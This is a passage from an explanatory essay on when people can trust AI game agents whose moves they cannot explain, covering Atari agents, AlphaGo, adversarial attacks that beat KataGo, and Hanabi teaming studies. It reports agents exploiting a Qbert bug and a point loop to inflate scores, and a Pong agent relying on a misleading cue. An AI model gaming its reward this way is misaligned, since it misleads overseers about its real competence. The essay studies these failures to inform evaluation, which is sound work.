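Discounting affects how far ahead an agent appears to plan. A common default for the discount factor, γ, is 0.99. At 15 decisions a second, a reward four seconds away is 60 decisions away and counts for about 0.55 of the same reward now (0.99 to the power of 60). A reward one minute away is 900 decisions away and counts for about one part in 8,500. Lintunen and Machado estimate that reaching the gun in Private Eye, an important step in solving the detective's case, takes about 600 consecutive correct decisions. At the start, an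 agent with a γ of 0.99 would value the gun at about a quarter of one per cent of its full worth. A person will readily spend 40 seconds fetching an important object, but such an agent would put a higher value on almost any points it could score along the way.

### What people know before they start

People also start a new game with knowledge the agent lacks. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They gave 40 people, without instructions, a simple game in which a robot has to use platforms and ladders to reach a princess. The players finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 action inputs. Another 40 people played the same game with different textures, so that nothing looked like a ladder, a fire or a princess, and took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning agent needed about 4 million inputs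 for either version. The familiar pictures did not help it because it had no knowledge of what they stood for.

Dubey and colleagues then built a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and enemies, and changed one kind of visual information at a time. A separate group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
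| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Platforms and ladders hard to tell from the background | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders hard to tell from the background, and no two of them alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All this visual information hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the visual information hidden, people explored almost at random, and many gave up. Seemingly sensible play therefore depends heavily on recognising objects. An agent trained from pixels has to learn any equivalent of this recognition from its rewards, and it learns only as much as it needs to earn them.

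The larger game was too big for the learning agents of the time, so the comparison between people and machines covers only one agent and one small game. The human results are much stronger, and they explain why what seems obvious to a player may not predict what an agent will do.

### The Breakout tunnel

People can understand some good learned strategies as soon as somebody points them out. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores by knocking bricks out. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) remark in *From Pixels to Actions* that people learn the game quickly because they have bounced balls off real walls. The best agents make a hole at one side of the wall and send the ball through it. The ball then bounces behind the bricks and knocks out many before it comes back to the paddle.

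At first, the agent can seem oddly fixated on one edge of the wall. Its purpose becomes clear once the ball gets behind the wall, because the strategy relies on facts about bouncing balls that human players also know. The reward also favours this strategy, since the points from many bricks broken in quick succession lose little value to discounting. Nothing comparable showed observers the purpose of AlphaGo's move 37, whose benefits came gradually and in several parts of the board.

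An agent can use a clever strategy and still play unreliably. The best Breakout agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained also used the hole. It averaged 105.7 points over 30 games with a standard deviation of 158, and from some starting conditions it lost quickly with only a few points. A person who had seen one of its good games would have badly overestimated it.

### A fault in Qbert

Other high scores come from faults in the game. The best-known case is also from Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who trained their agent with an evolution strategy. Unlike the methods described so far, this has no Q-values or discount factor. It makes 798 copies of a network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and lets every copy play one game. It then forms a new network from a weighted average of the 50 best, and repeats. Selection by final score is still learning by trial and error, and the network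 had almost the same design as DQN's, but the result is not evidence that DQN would have learned to exploit the same fault.

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours, and advances when every cube is done. One evolved agent finished the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the cubes began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. A professional player's reference score is 13,455. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way.

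The trick failed more often than it worked, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. The average over all 30 was still about 263,000 points, roughly 20 times the human reference, so anyone who judged the agent by its average would have thought it played consistently and brilliantly.

A second agent found a loop that did not rely on a bug. It waited until an enemy was beside it and then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. Killing the enemy earned enough points to regain the lost life, so the agent kept repeating this instead of trying to complete the level. The strategy is easy to explain to a player, who may even admire it. Whether it counts as insight or error depends on whether the aim is to score points, which was the agent's only training signal, or to play Qbert as its designers intended.

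### The Pong agent and its opponent's paddle

Qbert's blinking cubes make it obvious that something is wrong, but an agent can also play normally while relying on the wrong cue. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues trained a Pong agent on human-readable concepts, such as the distance between two objects, and examined how it made its decisions. It largely ignored the ball and positioned its paddle according to the height of its opponent's paddle.

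The agent can follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because Pong's program moves that paddle after the ball with a small delay. The correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball was above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide. Nothing in training penalised the agent for using this shortcut.

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether ordinary deep agents did the same by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents had similar drops. Before the change, saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect an agent's decision, had highlighted both paddles and the ball, so a person looking at them would have thought the agents were watching the right things.

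A missing paddle might also confuse a network because its training included no such picture. Delfosse and colleagues therefore used another version in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. This breaks only the link between paddle and ball, and agents still did badly, so general confusion is less likely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed the opponent from the inputs of their concept-based agent and retrained it, it could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent, which shows that the shortcut was unnecessary.

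This case resembles the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them. An observer watching a normal game would have no reason to question the agent. Even a very long record of wins against this opponent would not reveal the problem, because the opponent always follows the ball.

### Where people and agents look

Guo and colleagues measured how much agents and people attend to the same parts of the screen. They used eye-tracking data from expert players in six Atari games to train a model that predicts where a person would look. To map an agent's attention, they blurred small regions of the screen one at a time and recorded how much each blur changed the network's internal signals just before it chose an action. They then correlated this map with the predicted human one. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

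The average correlation with human attention was 0.170 for untrained networks, which already respond to conspicuous shapes, and 0.320 after training. Five agents trained from different random starting points had an average correlation of 0.924 with one another. They attended to much the same parts of the screen, which only partly matched where people look. Even the model trained to predict human gaze reached only 0.562 against real eye movements, so a perfect match with people is not a realistic standard.

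Agents that looked at the screen more like people do tended to score better. Similarity and score rose together during training, with an average correlation of 0.813, but any two quantities that both increase over time will correlate. The comparison between different learning algorithms is more informative, and it showed an average correlation of 0.631 over five games.

Designers usually leave the discount factor (γ) at its default, but changing it can make an agent play more or less like a person. It also changed what the agents attended to. In Breakout, they attended mainly to the ball when γ was 0.9 and to the number of lives left when it was 0.9999. Their attention was most like people's at 0.9. In Seaquest, agents with the usual γ of 0.99 attended to the oxygen gauge, while a person and the agents with 0.9 attended to an enemy coming from the left. The agents with 0.9 scored 15 per cent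 higher.

Guo and colleagues also examined the pictures just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, a treasure hunt through dangerous rooms, the agents' attention was less like a person's than usual, and they missed enemies that a person would have watched. Their attention was more like a person's than usual in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent attended to the ghost as a human player would but still ran into it. Seeing an agent attend to a danger is therefore a poor reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

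Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have limits. Eye movements don't show what a player keeps in memory, and saliency maps are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The Pong agents are a strong example of the second limit, since their maps included the ball. Changing the game tests an explanation more directly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two methods and relates differences in attention between learning algorithms to how well agents cope when Breakout's bricks change colour.

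### Games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the Pong test to many other games. They made more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, a collection called HackAtari, by overwriting values in a game's memory as it runs. Most of the changes should make a game easier for a person, or at least no harder. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and their coconuts are gone. In Space Invaders, the player's shields move sideways by one to three pixels, which people often do not notice.

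The researchers tested several kinds of agent on altered versions of 17 games, with one to four changes per game. Each agent had been trained on 200 million frames of the original games. Every kind scored lower on the altered versions overall. Concept-based agents, the type Delfosse and colleagues had used in Pong, had the smallest drop, at 20 per cent. IMPALA, which has a more elaborate network, was the most robust of the agents that learn directly from pixels. It stayed above the human reference on average, but in a closer comparison of 15 games it lost more than half its score in ten.

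For that comparison, 128 non-professional players (134 by another count in the same paper) each spent 10 to 15 minutes learning one original game, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Their scores were much higher on the altered version in 11 games and noticeably higher in two more. Scores were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and noticeably lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze. The agents did much worse than people on the new maze as well.

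Three features of the study's design make the contrast look larger than it may be in general. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them. The participants always played the altered version last, after nearly half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. And "easier" here means easier for people. Someone who knows what a car is can see at once that a parked one is harmless, but a network that has only seen moving cars has never encountered a road full of parked ones, and nothing in its training has shown that such a road is safer.

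This last point weakens the conclusion that every drop exposes a shortcut like the one in Pong, since some agents may have learned reasonable rules that do not extend to the new pictures. The point matters less to a person who has to predict the agent. Supervisors are likely to watch a machine more closely when its task gets harder and less closely when it gets easier, so with agents like these they could relax just as the agent begins to fail.

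## Whether a good record justifies trust in moves nobody understands

People rely every day on things they cannot explain. Doctors saw that aspirin helped their patients and prescribed it for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made a similar point about machines by asking, "How important is the interpretability of your taxi driver?" Zacharias and colleagues, who quote him, take him to mean that interpretability may not matter for some uses.

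A driver's past trips are direct evidence of whether a passenger will arrive safely and on time, while the driver's account of how they choose a route is indirect evidence and may be wrong. Insisting on a method that people recognise can also make the results worse. Zacharias and colleagues attribute this objection to Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, who had in mind the success of statistical models of language. AlphaGo, for example, could not have played move 37 if its developers had allowed only moves that a professional would have approved in advance.

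Zacharias and colleagues reply that in many applications, understanding a decision and being able to correct the process behind it matter more than getting the best possible result. They add in a footnote that the passenger stops being indifferent when the driver goes to the wrong airport.

Both comparisons also leave out much of what people know about drivers and medicines. The passenger knows that the driver has passed a test, sees the same road and wants to survive the trip. A new medicine gets its record from trials, in which researchers compare treated with untreated patients, look for side effects and report which groups they left out, so a doctor can tell which patients the result may not apply to. AlphaGo's spectators had a list of its wins but very little other knowledge of this kind.

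### Danks on predictability

A record is most useful if the machine will keep behaving as it has. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, the philosopher Danks (2017) doubts that people can count on this with autonomous systems. He separates two grounds for trust. He trusts his computer because he can predict what it will do, including when it will break down, whereas he trusts his wife because he understands her beliefs, values and personality, so she can surprise him without losing his trust.

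An autonomous system makes its own decisions, so it may act in ways people do not expect. This is often the reason for building one, and Danks gives AlphaGo's move 37 as an example. But it also makes it hard to base trust in the system on its predictability. Danks concludes that strong trust on that basis alone is arguably possible only for simpler, automatic machines.

People could instead trust a system because they understand its reasons, but Danks thinks nobody can learn those reasons just by watching it. People work out one another's reasons by assuming that others think roughly as they do, and this assumption fails for machines. When a ball rolls into the road, most drivers slow down in case a child is chasing it. A self-driving car might register only an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed. Passengers who expected it to be ready for the child would have misunderstood it all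 along. Designers could build cars that reason more like people, but Danks points out that this would be a massive change of direction, since machine learning has made enormous gains by not requiring humanlike methods.

Danks moves rather quickly from unpredictable actions to unpredictability in general. Nobody could reliably predict AlphaGo's next move, but by the end of game 3 many people would have predicted that it would win the next game. Similarly, LeCun's passenger predicts the arrival but not the route. People can keep this kind of trust through any number of surprising moves as long as the results stay good. Researchers do not always distinguish predictable actions from predictable results. In a list that Zacharias and colleagues draw from Lee and See, a dependable system has a good history of performance and also produces no surprises, and AlphaGo met only the first of these conditions.

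A record that predicts results is enough for someone who lets the system play a whole game. It is much less useful to an operator who has to accept or overrule each decision, because an average over past games does not show which move is an exception.

Heather Roff and Danks have raised a related worry about autonomous weapons. According to a summary by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, they argue that a system that learns from its environment may come to behave in ways that its human teammates do not expect or cannot understand, which could undermine their trust. CSET notes that people also tend to overtrust very complex systems, so the overall effect on trust is hard to predict. If a weapon keeps adapting after its trials, its past results are also weaker grounds for trust, because it is no longer quite the system that the testers approved.

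### Game 4 and move 78

AlphaGo had won the first three games when it played Lee Sedol in the fourth, on 13 March 2016. Lee, playing white, took territory along the edges, let AlphaGo build influence at the top and in the centre, and then invaded. Commentators had begun to think his position was hopeless when he played move 78, a wedge between black stones in the centre. Gu Li called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it at all. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79 and played a series of very poor moves between moves 87 and 101. It resigned after Lee's move 180.

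David Ormerod, who covered the match for Go Game Guru, thought the later moves were typical of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. When such a program falls behind, it may find that every solid move probably loses, and choose a threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it. Ormerod suspected that the search had neglected the line of play that began with Lee's wedge. This is plausible, because the program searches moves less when it gives them a low prior probability, including its opponent's moves.

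Spectators had reason to read the strange moves either as mistakes or as good moves they didn't understand. The moves were bad by ordinary standards, but so was move 167 of game 2, and AlphaGo had won that game. Anyone who went by its record would have given it the benefit of the doubt again.

A strong player could do better than that by reading out the position. A threat that gains nothing after the obvious answer is a poor move, whatever the program's overall plan. This check works for moves with an immediate local purpose, which move 37 did not have.

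AlphaGo's own estimate of its chances would have been of limited help to a supervisor. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind explained that the program made its mistake at move 79, when it put its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and that the estimate did not plunge until about move 87. The supervisor would have had no warning for AlphaGo's next three turns. The fault was that the estimate took too long to reflect the changed position. The 70 per cent figure does not itself prove a fault, since a program with accurate estimates should lose three in ten of such games.

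The wins in AlphaGo's record can also contain serious errors. AlphaGo won the fifth game, although Hassabis said it had made a "bad mistake" early on. Michael Redmond speculated that it had missed the "tombstone squeeze", a long sequence that human players learn to recognise as a pattern.

### How an amateur-level opponent beat KataGo

Lee found a weakness in AlphaGo while playing well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a deliberate search for weaknesses in KataGo, which also learns by self-play and was then the strongest Go program available to the public.

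The researchers trained an adversary program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the weights and could make only legal moves. It was rewarded for beating this one opponent, so it didn't have to become good at Go in general.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. One could dismiss this as a technicality, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely.

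The researchers then repeated the training against the protected version and found a more serious flaw. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo does not detect the danger in time to save the stones.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 simulations | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 50 | 82% |
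| 10 million simulations | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on expensive home equipment, so more search helps but is not a practical remedy. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chances of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, a much worse failure than AlphaGo's estimate of 70 per cent in game 4.

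The adversary is a weak player, although it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points in game records the researchers published as *Human games*. People can usually predict who will win from the players' strength, but they would wrongly expect KataGo to beat the adversary.

People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, another author of the study, learned it from the adversary's games. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The Financial Times placed him one level below the top amateur ranking. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to be virtually certain of beating anyone.

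Wang and colleagues report that others, including KataGo's main developer, David Wu, have reproduced the attack on KataGo. Human players have also used it against the programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. Wang and colleagues also describe separate research in which a specially trained opponent won 65 per cent of its games against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. The copy searched 800 positions per move. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot check whether it had the same flaw, but the results against related programs make that seem likely.

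KataGo's record before this was excellent. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it to practise and to analyse games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw. Someone who defends trust based on results can fairly say that the record was accurate for the games people had played. But publishing the attack changed the conditions. Training the adversary had taken about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, whereas a player could now copy it just by studying some games.

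The result also supports Danks's claim about watching. A human who could read the complicated fights that KataGo reads would notice that a large ring of their own stones was about to be captured, so people naturally expect the program to notice too. It is much less clear that an explanation of KataGo's ordinary moves would have corrected that expectation. Wang and colleagues found a few signals deep in the network that differed sharply between ring-shaped groups and nearly identical groups with a gap, but they knew where to look because the adversary had already exposed the flaw.

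### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning, and in one test it lost all 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent at 4,096 simulations per move, still using a ring with slight changes.

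*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested more ambitious defences. Several of the researchers had worked on the original attack. They first examined later versions of KataGo, whose developers had kept adding examples of the attack to its training. They then ran nine rounds of training the defender against the latest adversary and a new adversary against the defender. Finally, they replaced the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. Its developer had suggested that it might therefore judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. The researchers trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it won two of three games against professionals.

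In each case they trained new adversaries against the finished defence.

| Program under attack | Type of attack | Program's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
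| Program after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and part of its input marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

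The defences made the programs harder to beat. The 4 per cent in the table is down from the 97 per cent that the first ring attack achieved with the same amount of search. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had been trained on. But none withstood every newly trained adversary, and none made a program as hard to fool in this way as a person is.

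Most of these attacks exploit the same weakness. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer pointed out that attacks which look different, including the one on the vision transformer, all capture a ring-shaped group. The variations are minor to a human player and about equally easy to defend against. The networks seem to have learned separate responses to particular rings without learning the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits may never need to correct its misjudgement of such groups.

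No later defence appears to have solved the problem. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites KataGo as a leading program that makes serious blunders against opponents whom amateurs can beat. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or against a population of opponents with different strategies. These ideas may work, but in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

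### How far a record extends

Simple statistics can show how much to infer from a run of successes such as AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record against professionals. If Master's chance of losing each game was p, and the games were independent, its chance of winning all 60 was (1 − p)⁶⁰. With p at 5 per cent, that is about 0.046, so a loss rate that high is unlikely. With p at 1 per cent, it is about 0.55, so the record is consistent with a loss rate of one game in a hundred.

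As a rule of thumb, if a system succeeds in n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure. Few operators of a new aircraft system or weapon will have nearly that many, and this lack of evidence matters most where a single failure could kill people.

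The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Even a long record contains few rare situations, and good results in common situations can hide bad results in rare ones, as they did with the Pong agents that followed their opponent's paddle. The assumption fails altogether against a hostile opponent, however many games the system has played against ordinary ones. KataGo would very probably have won 60 games in a row against professionals, yet it lost almost every game to an adversary trained to produce the positions it misjudged.

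A good record justifies relying on an unfamiliar strategy in the conditions that produced the record, even if nobody can explain the individual moves. It justifies little trust in rare conditions and almost none against someone looking for a weakness. Zacharias and colleagues recommend that people train alongside a system to learn its "trust envelope", meaning where they can and cannot trust it. KataGo's users had done something similar for years without finding the ring attack, because they were trying to play good Go. Tests by people trying to make a system fail provide better evidence, though if they find no weakness, how reassuring that is depends on how hard they looked.

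In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can confirm an unfamiliar result by testing each step of a formal proof against fixed rules, so nobody has to follow the argument. There is usually no such check for a single move in Go, and even a win shows only that the move was good enough against that opponent.

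## What unfamiliar behaviour does to people's trust in a teammate

The commentators who misread AlphaGo's move 37 lost nothing. Lee Sedol had more at stake, but he could see the whole board and reply without knowing why AlphaGo had played there. People who work alongside a program are often worse off, because their next decision depends on what its last action meant. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, and the US Air Force studied this problem using the cooperative card game Hanabi in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021).

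### Hints and conventions in Hanabi

In the two-player game, the players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Each player holds five cards and can see their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- **Play a card.** If it is the next one in its pile, the team gains a point. If not, the card is lost and the team takes a strike. Three strikes end the game.
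- **Discard a card.** This earns back a hint token.
- **Give a hint.** This costs one of the team's eight tokens and points out every card of one colour, or of one number, in the partner's hand.

A perfect score is 25. Apart from giving hints, players may not talk or signal to each other, and they have too few hints to describe every card, so experienced players use each hint to convey more than its literal content. For example, a player who gets a hint about a newly drawn card may take it to mean "play it now", even without knowing both the card's colour and its number. Players also learn something about what their partner knows when the partner plays or discards a card.

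Such conventions work only if both players use the same ones. A program trained by self-play plays with a copy of itself, so any code can work, and its reward does not favour codes that people would recognise. Siu and colleagues mention learned agents that use a colour hint to tell a partner to discard the fifth card in its hand.

Suppose the red pile has reached 1 and such an agent points out a red card that its human partner has just drawn. The partner plays it, but it is a red 3. The team has spent a hint, taken a strike and lost the card, and the partner still holds the card they should have discarded. If the other red 3 has already gone, the red pile can never get past 2, and the best possible score drops from 25 to 22.

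A convention that singles out one of five cards can add up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information to a hint. A partner who does not know the convention misses this extra information. A partner who applies a different convention is worse off, because they act on something the hinter did not mean. The hint's literal content, such as that the card is red, is still true, but it is rarely enough to play well.

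Programs have the same trouble with one another. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired together. Siu and colleagues collected published scores for several learned programs, though the test conditions varied:

| Program | With a copy of itself | With programs it had not trained with | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
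| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

A program that coordinates well with unfamiliar programs may still do badly with people. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average score of 17 for pairs of people on one online platform. That figure is only a rough guide, because online players often quit a game once they can no longer get a perfect score.

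### The Lincoln Laboratory experiment

Siu and colleagues chose Other-Play as their learned agent because its developers had designed it to work with partners it had not trained with. Its training discourages arbitrary codes, such as giving red a special meaning when any other colour would work as well. The other agent, SmartBot, follows rules that a programmer wrote and uses common human conventions. It scored 23.0 when paired with a copy of itself. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

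Twenty-nine adults each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied the order of the agents because people improve with practice, and these players did score higher in their second set of games. After every game, the players rated 12 statements on a seven-point scale. At the end they answered eight questions comparing the two agents, including which one they trusted more.

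The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71). This does not prove that the agents were equally good, since 29 people is a small group and individual results varied widely. In the final comparison, however, players clearly favoured SmartBot on trust, reliability, mutual understanding, skill at Hanabi and overall preference, and were divided only on mental workload.

Scoring higher with an agent did not make players prefer it. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57 with Other-Play against 28 with SmartBot, 68 against 48, and 70 against 35. Across all players, ratings of how poorly the agent played did not correlate significantly with the score.

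During the games, one player complained that Other-Play did not act on several hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Similar frustration led some players to stop trying to coordinate. Siu and colleagues found that players often gave low ratings for mental workload because they had stopped trying. A designer might otherwise take those ratings as a sign that the agent was easy to work with.

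After individual games, players' responses to "I do not trust the agent" did not differ significantly between the agents, but when asked which agent they trusted more, players clearly chose SmartBot. A direct comparison may reveal differences that separate ratings miss. The ratings after each game did differ on comfort and teamwork, though, so players may have found Other-Play unpleasant to work with before they were ready to call it untrustworthy.

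The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did on comfort, teamwork and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues relate this to the psychologist Gary Klein's account of expertise, in which experts recognise typical situations and so avoid working each one out from scratch. Much of that knowledge is useless with a partner whose conventions are strange. As further support, the researchers report that experience correlated significantly with the score only in games with SmartBot. However, the correlations were 0.25 for SmartBot and 0.19 for Other-Play, and so small a difference is weak evidence.

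### Telling surprise from error

Players may have disliked Other-Play's moves because they were unfamiliar or because some of them were bad. The same group looked into this in a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025). Each of the 241 participants played four games with each of two agents, drawn at random from a set of eight. Participants could press a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable, a word the researchers deliberately did not define.

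They then counted two kinds of plain error: discarding a card known from the available information to be playable, and playing a card known to be unplayable. The agent had made the first error in 13 per cent of the cases where players pressed the button after a discard, and the second in 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card. Both errors are rare, so players were clearly reacting to them, but most of the moves they marked were neither kind of error. Some of those moves may have been mistakes that take longer to show, and others may have been sound moves that the player did not understand.

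Siu and colleagues also compared agents' scores with a teamwork rating, the sum of six answers on topics such as trust, predictability and understanding. Players earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had reason to value a partner who helped them score. The correlation between score and teamwork rating was only 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded. At 0.20, the score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Because the rating combines several judgements, it cannot show whether trust follows the score more closely than, say, a feeling of being understood does.

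Measures that the researchers took from games between programs sometimes did better. One of these, called instantaneous coordination, captures how much a player's action tells an observer about the partner's next one:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often action a is followed by the partner's action b, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. The result is zero if the partner's actions are unrelated to the player's. Its correlation with the teamwork rating was 0.33 when the random agent was excluded. That figure comes from fitting a curve, which assumes that people like a moderate amount of coordination best. With only seven agents, a curve can fit better than a straight line by chance.

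Siu and colleagues conclude that designers should have agents avoid moves that look irrational, even if those moves help later. They mention AlphaGo's move 37 as an example, and suggest either training such moves out of a teammate or explaining them to people beforehand. Training them out would also prevent discoveries like move 37.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, found an even larger gap between learned and rule-based partners. Each of their 94 students played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a program whose rules came from human play, and two with a learned agent. The students rated how cooperative each partner seemed, using 15 statements scored from 1 to 6. The average ratings were 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the learned agent. On the statement about predictability,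 the person and the rule-based program both averaged 3.7, and the learned agent averaged 2.3.

The students learned whether each partner was human just before they rated it. This may have affected how they compared people with programs, but it does not explain the gap between the two programs. Poor play might explain that gap, because the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with others. Attig and colleagues did not measure trust in this experiment. Students' ratings of cooperation were closely related to their ratings of competence, so the result does not show whether the gap came from unfamiliar play or poor play.

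### Predictability with accuracy held fixed

A cleaner test would compare equally skilled partners that differ in predictability. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) note in *Controllable Complementarity* that people often report wanting predictable teammates in surveys, but that few experiments have tested the effects of predictability.

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), thirty people defended cities from falling missiles in a video game, with help from agents that aimed the gun. The person fired every shot and could take over the aiming at any time. When the researchers ran the agents alone, two hit about 70 per cent of missiles and two hit about 30 per cent. In each pair, one agent's aim was consistently off in the same direction, such as above and to the right, while the other's errors were random. A fifth agent aimed perfectly.

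After each 90-second round, players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11. The researchers also measured reliance by how long the player controlled the aim.

| Agent | Trust rating | Seconds the player spent aiming | Missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, consistent errors | 7.8 | 5.3 | 82% |
| Accurate, random errors | 6.3 | 10.6 | 72% |
| Inaccurate, consistent errors | 2.2 | 24.2 | 60% |
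| Inaccurate, random errors | 2.2 | 27.7 | 58% |
| Perfect | 10.6 | 1.0 | 98% |
| No agent | – | 25.1 | 64% |

Among the accurate agents, players trusted the predictable one more, took over from it for half as much time, and destroyed more missiles. Among the inaccurate agents, predictability made no difference to trust, but those trust ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale that a small difference might not have shown up.

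Players' trust ratings in the questionnaire were consistent with their behaviour. The ratings were higher when players spent less time aiming (a correlation of −0.80), and they correlated less strongly with the share of missiles destroyed (0.61). Both correlations cover agents that range from poor to flawless, so they would probably be weaker for a set of similar agents.

The experiment held the agents' accuracy fixed, but not the team's results. Players could learn to correct a consistent error, so they did better with that agent and may have trusted it more partly for that reason. The agents also followed scripts that differed only in how they went wrong, and none of them did anything both surprising and good. The results are therefore good evidence that people trust a partner more when they can anticipate its mistakes, but only indirect evidence about how they would treat a teammate that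 made a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

### Learned partners that people like

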